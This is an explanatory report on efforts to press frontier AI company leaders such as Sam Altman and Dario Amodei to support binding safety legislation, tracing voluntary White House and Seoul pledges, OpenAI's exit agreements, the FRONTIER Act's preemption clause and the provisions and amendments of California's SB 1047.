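# Pressing AI company leaders to back binding safety laws instead of voluntary commitments

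## What advocates ask AI company leaders to do

A few companies, which AI policy specialists call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have warned that such models could help an attacker build a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks or escape human control, and since 2023 they have asked governments for rules. By late November 2026 Congress had passed none, though California and New York had their own laws. Much of what these companies do about safety therefore still rests on voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that a company can break or change without legal penalty.

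Advocates argue that an executive who says AI could be catastrophic and governments should regulate it should support an enforceable bill once one exists. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and their former boss, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposed a test for Anthropic in a November 2026 post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay on what AI legislation should contain, and Bullock suggested writing the bill it describes and then having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports or opposes that bill.

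Nonprofits and legislators also press for binding laws, alongside former employees and policy lawyers. Encode, a small nonprofit that works on state AI bills, had three full-time staff in October 2025 (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* also lists Encode's campaign against federal limits on state AI laws. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that blog posts are nice but "laws are better."

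These advocates do not all want the same law. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, while Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's own proposals and doubts only that Anthropic will fight for them. They all judge a company by what it does when there is a specific bill to support.

Most of the pressure falls on Altman and Amodei. Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation in May 2023, before most of his rivals had said much, and critics have quoted that testimony back at him ever since. Amodei has written a lot that advocates can hold him to. According to Common Dreams, his November 2026 proposals are more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own plan in July 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was working on one. Elon Musk of xAI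 has mostly endorsed what the others wrote.

### What makes a law binding

A binding law is a statute that a public authority or a court can enforce against a company. It differs from a pledge in who writes the duty, who can change it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Under a voluntary commitment, a company writes its own safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given this as a reason for legislation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises a 2025 opinion piece in which he noted that the leading companies already disclosed how they test their models, but argued that their incentive to do so might change as the models grow more powerful.

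It is hard for outsiders to check whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes companies that claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) but didn't let outsiders see the results or even what the testers had looked for. A company that breaks a commitment risks bad press and perhaps losing some staff or customers. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* recommended that companies define their own enforcement mechanisms, since no government would enforce the pledges.

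Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Congress would write the companies' duties and only Congress could repeal them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026. Independent organisations with a federal licence would assess the companies' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under an earlier draft from the same sponsors, auditors would have come in every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in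 Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The first frontier AI laws fall between these two cases. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes them as legislation built around the companies' voluntary frameworks, which attaches consequences to violations but leaves the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to verify that they follow them. Such a law is binding on the fourth question but resembles a pledge on the first and third. An executive who supports one has agreed to a penalty for breaking the company's own policy, which is a real concession but a much smaller one than accepting a standard that somebody else wrote.

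Several people told Transformer that the voluntary commitments were a good first step, because companies can adopt them faster than a legislature can act and lawmakers get to see a prototype of a rule before they write one. But a pledge binds only those who make it and keep it, as Amodei concedes. In his November 2026 essay, he argued that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely, a single defector could still endanger everyone (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If he is right, even a company that keeps every promise has a selfish reason to want a statute, since the statute would hold its competitors to the same promises. This is a large part of why advocates find it so hard to accept when safety-minded companies oppose binding laws.

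### How a bill moves, and what preemption does

Many of the fights took place in California, where several of these companies have their headquarters. A bill starts in one house of the Legislature (SB means it started in the Senate). A policy committee hears it and often amends it, a fiscal committee reviews its cost to the state, and then the full house votes. The other house repeats the process, and the first house must agree to any changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but they almost never do, so the governor's decision is opponents' last good chance to stop a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the first major frontier AI bill, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

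Companies and advocacy groups can send letters at each of these stages, and committee staff list the supporters and opponents in the analysis that legislators read before a hearing. In a support-if-amended letter, an organisation says it will support the bill only if the author makes specific changes. This gives the organisation some leverage while the text can still change, but the letter isn't legally binding. Authors commonly accept some changes and refuse others, and the organisation must then decide whether to support the amended bill. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 and, after the author amended the bill, judged it probably beneficial on balance.

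Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal law automatically prevails over a state law that directly conflicts with it, but Congress can go further and forbid states to legislate on a topic at all. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) points out that those duties were the core of a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The federal bill has an exception for state rules that protect minors, and in November Trahan published an explanation under which more protective state laws would survive. The federal bill could add to California's protections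 or remove some of them, depending on which reading ended up in the statute.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to block state AI regulation for ten years without setting a national standard, and Amodei objected that this would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The 2026 proposals did offer something in exchange, and people now argue about whether it is enough. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and otherwise rely on the ordinary rule that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it.

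It is hard to judge a company's sincerity from its support for a federal AI safety bill, because the company can truthfully call the bill regulation and still end up with fewer duties than it had before.

### Five kinds of evidence

What would count as support, then? Advocates look at roughly five things, which differ in how much a company gives up by offering them.

The least demanding request is that leaders call for regulation in general terms. In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer gathered more than 20 technology executives and civil rights advocates and asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that everyone raised a hand but that they did not agree on the steps. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, later called the whole series of meetings a stalling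 tactic and said the proposals it produced were "no substitute for enforceable law".

Calls for regulation have become more specific since. By July 2026, according to Axios, Amodei wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A detailed proposal is riskier for a leader than general support for regulation, because critics can compare it with the next bill, but it still doesn't commit the company to anything.

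Advocates next ask leaders to take a public position on a named bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said it would prefer federal rules, but it accepted specific duties, including reporting safety incidents within 15 days, and the possibility of fines. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company's reasoning: "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington." An endorsement is worth more while the votes are still uncertain, because the company takes a risk that it would avoid by waiting to praise the law until the governor had signed it.

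The amendments a company seeks show which parts of a bill it objects to. Companies describe both a request to delete a penalty and a request to add a reporting duty as "engagement", so what matters is whether an amendment would strengthen or weaken the bill. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which on its face is a request for a stricter law. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 were harder to classify. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of them but still held up Anthropic's conduct as a better example than OpenAI's.

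Companies spend money and use up political favours on lobbying and campaigns, so these are a better guide to their priorities than statements are. But federal lobbying reports only show which bills a company worked on. Companies don't have to report whether they supported or opposed them, so a large total proves only that the company cared. In November 2026, Bullock complained that Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", and said this bill would do none of what Amodei recommends in his essay.

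Anthropic had drafted that bill itself, and a company's own draft is the fifth and most revealing kind of evidence. Bill text has to settle who decides that a model is too dangerous, which a general call for regulation can leave open. Anthropic's draft, which reached the press in October 2026, let the government block a model only with a federal judge's order, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden certain state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz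 granted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but took the text as a fair guide to what Anthropic would settle for.

This ordering is rough. Endorsing a bill that the rest of the industry strongly opposes may well be harder for a company than funding a modest lobbying effort. Drafting a bill is also the most direct way for a company to get rules that suit it, so it can rank high on effort even if the bill is weak.

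### Opposing a bill while wanting regulation

A company can oppose a particular bill and still be sincere about regulation, because people who agree that AI needs rules disagree about what kind. In 2023 Altman proposed licensing and testing requirements, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licensing, according to Tech Brew (2023). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also favoured regulating AI risk, but in remarks previewed by Michigan Public (2023) he rejected licensing outright because it would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents". If a licensing bill had come up that autumn, IBM could have opposed it without contradicting its support for regulation.

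Krishna is worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a startup lacks to get through a complicated certification process. So a company's support for a bill can be as suspect as its opposition, and some critics will attack either one.

A company may also think a bill goes too far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic would be acting on its stated view if it opposed the Sanders and Casar ban. Supporters of regulation object to some bills too. Fiefia, who has tried to pass a frontier safety law in Utah, criticises the federal bill for its three-year limit on state rules, and told the panel that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

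Companies' most common argument against state bills is that the rules should be national. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argues that consistent federal guidelines would help innovation and startups and keep America ahead of China. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that states could define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements, and that the cost would hurt small firms most.

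The argument for regulating AI through federal rather than state law is reasonable when Congress is about to act. It is much weaker when Congress is not, because the practical alternative to a state bill is then no law. Saunders and Kokotajlo also made a point that the companies have found hard to answer: a state law does not prevent a federal one, since Congress can preempt California's law if it later legislates. A company that wants national rules could therefore support a state bill in the meantime, as Anthropic did with SB 53. The advocates are concerned about companies that oppose state bills for being state bills and then oppose the federal bill for some other reason.

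## Calls for regulation and the first voluntary pledges, May 2023 to June 2024

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and asked for regulation. Critics who say that an AI company asked for regulation and then fought it are usually referring to this request.

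### What Altman asked of the Senate

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would enact if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman named three, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He would set safety standards that included tests a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. And he would require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit models against those standards.

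Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pressed Altman on the licence, asking whether a company would have more incentive to behave well if the agency could put it out of business. Altman agreed and said this should "clearly" be among the agency's powers.

This was a request for binding law, and on blocking a model it went further than Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, which would require a judge's order. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

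The other witnesses disagreed about whether a new agency was needed. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told Graham she didn't think it was necessary and preferred rules for particular high-risk uses of AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of the industry, supported an agency and wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He also warned the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us.'"

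Later quotations of Altman's request tend to omit its limits. In his opening remarks he said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements, and his written statement offered registration as an alternative to licensing. More importantly, he told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. He said such systems might take a long time to arrive. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia later asked where the threshold should lie, Altman said that a limit on computing power would be easier to apply, but he also suggested a threshold based on whether a model could manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, or help to create novel biological agents. An agency that read the first of these capabilities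 broadly might have required a licence for GPT-4, but his answer to Hirono suggests that he was asking Congress to regulate products that OpenAI did not yet sell.

### The AI Act: a threat to leave and a white paper

The European Union was meanwhile writing a law that could apply to products OpenAI already sold. The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by risk and put heavy duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on those it classed as "high risk". Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft, above all that it might put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the high-risk class. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quoted him: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating".

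Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, two days after threatening to quit Europe, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

This episode may not show much on its own, since Altman had also said that OpenAI would try to comply and that the law was "not inherently flawed". The company's lobbying is better evidence, because OpenAI put its requests in writing and did not expect the public to read them. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME got from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high risk by default.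 In September 2022 the company followed up with a seven-page white paper.

In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its output could pass for human work, and said the Act's labelling rules would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from. It also wanted to be able to update its models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess them, a request that is hard to describe as weakening the Act.

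The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, which left out the amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result. Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states before the text became law.

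Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, thought the white paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". In his view, OpenAI had told politicians to regulate it, then refused when they proposed to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. OpenAI replied in part that it had written the paper in 2022 at policymakers' request, and that since then the Act had changed a good deal and the company had spoken publicly about how fast the technology was advancing.

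OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony, so its position could have changed in between. But Altman made the same objection to the high-risk label in London a week after testifying, so the company had not changed its mind on that point. The two positions are compatible if Altman's answer to Hirono is taken literally, as a call for strict rules for much more powerful models later and light ones for OpenAI's current models. That view is coherent, and some people with no stake in OpenAI share it, but it is also the form of support for regulation that burdens an AI company least. An official who dealt with OpenAI in 2022 complained to TIME that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

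### What companies promised the White House and in Seoul

Congress didn't create the agency. Blumenthal had also said in his opening statement that the industry need not wait for Congress, and within ten weeks the Biden administration announced a set of voluntary commitments. Seven companies agreed to them in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

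The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team major new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to self-replicate (the example Altman gave Kennedy). They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to limit access to staff who needed it. They also promised to publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The other five commitments cover sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as disease.

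The promises in this text were weaker than they sound. Commitments that refer to particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023. This exempted GPT-4, which Altman apparently also wanted to exempt from licensing. The text also set no thresholds, so although companies had to look for dangerous capabilities, no test result obliged them to delay or withhold a model.

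There was also no penalty for breaking the commitments. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes them as non-binding, and Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Blumenthal held another hearing four days after the announcement. He praised the administration for recognising the need to act but objected that the commitments were vague and unenforceable (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023)).

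The Seoul commitments of May 2024 dealt with the missing thresholds. On the first day of the second international summit on AI safety, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included the large American firms as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Meta and xAI signed too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

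Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company had to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it would stay below that point. Signatories also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and repeated the White House pledges on red-teaming and protecting unreleased weights. Their strongest promise, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, was not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

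On paper that is a promise to stop, and it goes about as far as the rules Altman had offered to let an agency impose. But each company would choose its own thresholds. Tech Monitor noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition, although they had pledged to take advice from governments and other outsiders. A company could keep its word by setting the threshold so high that no model it planned to build would reach it. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the change publicly. As before, a company that published nothing faced no penalty.

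### The case for voluntary pledges

Governments may still have been right to ask for pledges despite these weaknesses, because in 2023 the alternative was often nothing. Durbin told the May hearing that Congress was "not designed" to deal with rapid technological change, and that the Senate existed to slow things down. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than two years later the EU was still negotiating it. Pledges could also cover companies in California, Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Beijing at once, which no single legislature could have done by statute.

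There was also a good scientific reason to be cautious about legislation. A law requiring models to pass a test before release needs a test that works, and in 2023 nobody had a settled one. Marcus told the senators that even a model's accuracy was hard to measure, since the model may have seen the test questions in its training data. A year later, 16 of the best-informed companies could not offer a shared definition of intolerable risk. A law from that period could easily have kept a bad test in use for years, while a company that discovers its evaluation is useless can replace it the same week. Kennedy seemed to have a similar concern when he asked the witnesses to assume that Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway.

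Finally, pledges can serve as models for later law. According to the White House text, the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The state frontier laws later built on the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul.

But a company may also regulate itself to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, the people who would benefit from a law must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get it. A firm can dissuade them by cutting its pollution enough that the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth the effort of campaigning for it. Maxwell and his co-authors then checked this against American data on toxic emissions. Firms cut their emissions more where membership of conservation groups was growing and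 the threat of regulation was therefore greater.

This needn't be bad for the public. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a law would bring the public a benefit of 10 and the campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If the industry voluntarily provides a benefit of 7, a law would add only 3, so nobody will spend 4 to get it. The public ends up with 7 rather than 6, and the industry avoids the full burden of the law. Maxwell and his co-authors set out conditions under which both sides gain in this way.

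The argument is harder to apply to AI because it depends on the firm actually delivering the 7. People can roughly measure emissions, but they can seldom check red-teaming, so a company may prevent a law while providing very little. It therefore matters a great deal whether the companies kept their pledges, and researchers later tried to count how many they had kept. The theory also gives advocates a reason to keep threatening legislation even if they like voluntary commitments, since in the model only the threat makes firms offer anything.

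### Why competition can undo a pledge

Even a company that intends to keep its promise may find it expensive to do so while its rivals are breaking theirs. Blumenthal worried at the 2023 hearing about a "race to the bottom", and Marcus thought one had begun. He said Microsoft and OpenAI's push into web search had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and give safety less weight.

In this hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, have both promised to run a slow and costly safety test before releasing their next model. Each now decides privately whether to run it. The numbers are made up and represent each company's gain, in any unit of profit.

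| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping gets it to market first. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A gains 1 by skipping in either case, and so does B, so both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or dishonest, and a sincere speech by either chief executive doesn't change the payoffs.

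A law changes a company's incentives by adding a fine. The expected cost of skipping testing is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and testing becomes the better choice once this exceeds the gain from skipping, set here at 1. With a fine of 5, the chance of detection must be above 20 percent. If inspectors catch only one offender in twenty, the fine must be above 20. Even a large fine may deter nobody if there are no inspectors. The White House and Seoul commitments carried no fine, so even perfect detection would have added no legal cost.

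Unlike A and B, real companies face this choice repeatedly, so pledges could work on their own. If each company tests as long as the other does, and stops for good once it sees the other skip testing, then testing is the better choice for any company that values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But this works only if each company can see what the other did, and a company that expects the first developer of AGI to win everything may care very little about the next round.

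The example also leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and staff resignations, which all work something like a fine. Testing might also pay for itself, since a company whose model misbehaves in public will lose customers. If those effects are worth more than 1 in total, there is no dilemma and the pledge holds. But the table leaves out the public too. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside both companies, so an outcome that suits A and B could still be terrible. And a government cannot use its national law to fine a third company in a country that has no such law.

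The strength of the competition argument therefore depends on how much a company gains by skipping what it pledged to do, which outsiders can't observe. I think the argument gives companies a reason to want a law with inspectors, but doesn't prove that every pledge will fail. Amodei later gave a similar reason for legislation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 there were no inspectors, so if a company skipped a test, the people who noticed would mostly be its own employees. That May, in the same week as the Seoul summit, the public learned that OpenAI had been making it very costly for former employees to speak out.

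Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the shares in the company's profits they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

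Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and removed the terms from its exit paperwork.

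The agreements made a broken promise less likely to be detected. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models and report the results, and the people best placed to say whether it had done this properly stood to lose a large part of their savings if they said it had not.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed by name. That September, Saunders testified before the subcommittee that had heard Altman (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

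The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and most of what worried the signatories was legal. An employee who revealed that OpenAI had rushed a safety test might have no protection, because the company would have broken a promise but not the law.

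"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter from current and former AI company employees, asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over safety, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. It accepted that companies have real trade secrets to protect. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and already had an anonymous hotline.

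All four requests were for voluntary commitments. The signatories had explained why nobody could rely on companies to disclose risks voluntarily, but no existing law would protect them from punishment for speaking, so they had to ask the same companies to promise not to punish them. A bill with whistleblower protections, SB 1047, was already moving through the California Legislature.

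## SB 1047, the first bill to test those calls, February to September 2024

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (later renamed Encode). Nathan Calvin, who later became Encode's general counsel, worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

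Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, he said it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". If he was right, a company that had made those commitments but opposed the bill was objecting only to having them enforced.

### What the final text required

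The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would also have applied to companies that spent more than $10 million to fine-tune such a model (train it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

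The bill applied only to developers that passed both the computing and the cost threshold. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million one year and prices then halved, a developer could do twice as much computing before the bill applied. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly defends the bill, legislators added the cost threshold because they expected smaller companies to be able to afford 10²⁶ operations as prices fell and wanted to exempt them.

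The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. The bill didn't define "mass casualties".

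Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it, and could use it internally only for training, testing and complying with the law.

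The bill required developers to take reasonable care, roughly what a sensible developer would do in the same position. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company whose rivals all had weak protocols could cite them in its defence, although that wouldn't settle the case. Brookings argued that ordinary negligence law already required reasonable care from AI developers. If so, this part of the bill would have added little burden or protection.

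The bill would have required developers to have a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026. It would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

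The bill also addressed a concern of the "Right to Warn" signatories by protecting whistleblowers. It barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The bill also required developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The signatories had wanted protection for employees who went to the press when other channels failed, but the bill added none.

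The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but could get the main fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

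Under the final text of SB 1047, a violation that caused one injury could lead to a fine, and the clause on court orders did not require any harm. Brookings described the bill more narrowly, writing that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent.

### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested. Wiener said the amendments addressed the industry's core concerns, though they did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by all stakeholders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). This table compares the final text with the California Legislature's draft of 3 July 2024.

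| Provision | Draft of 3 July | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care | Weaker |
| Test plan | Name the tests and the results that would be good enough | Describe a testing procedure | Weaker |
| Annual compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no criminal penalty | Weaker |
| Oversight body | Five-member board and a new Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board, with an existing agency writing the rules | Weaker |
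| Main fine | For any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Weaker |
| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition | Stronger |
| Shutdown | Any covered model | Only models the developer controls | Narrower |
| Fine-tuned models | Computing threshold only | Added $10 million cost threshold | Narrower |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026, with a redacted report published | Stronger |
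| Safety protocol | Copy to the new division | Redacted copy published | Stronger |
| Ban on using a dangerous model | Commercial and public use | Most internal use too | Stronger |
| Prices | Public, uniform price schedules for models and computing | None | Removed |

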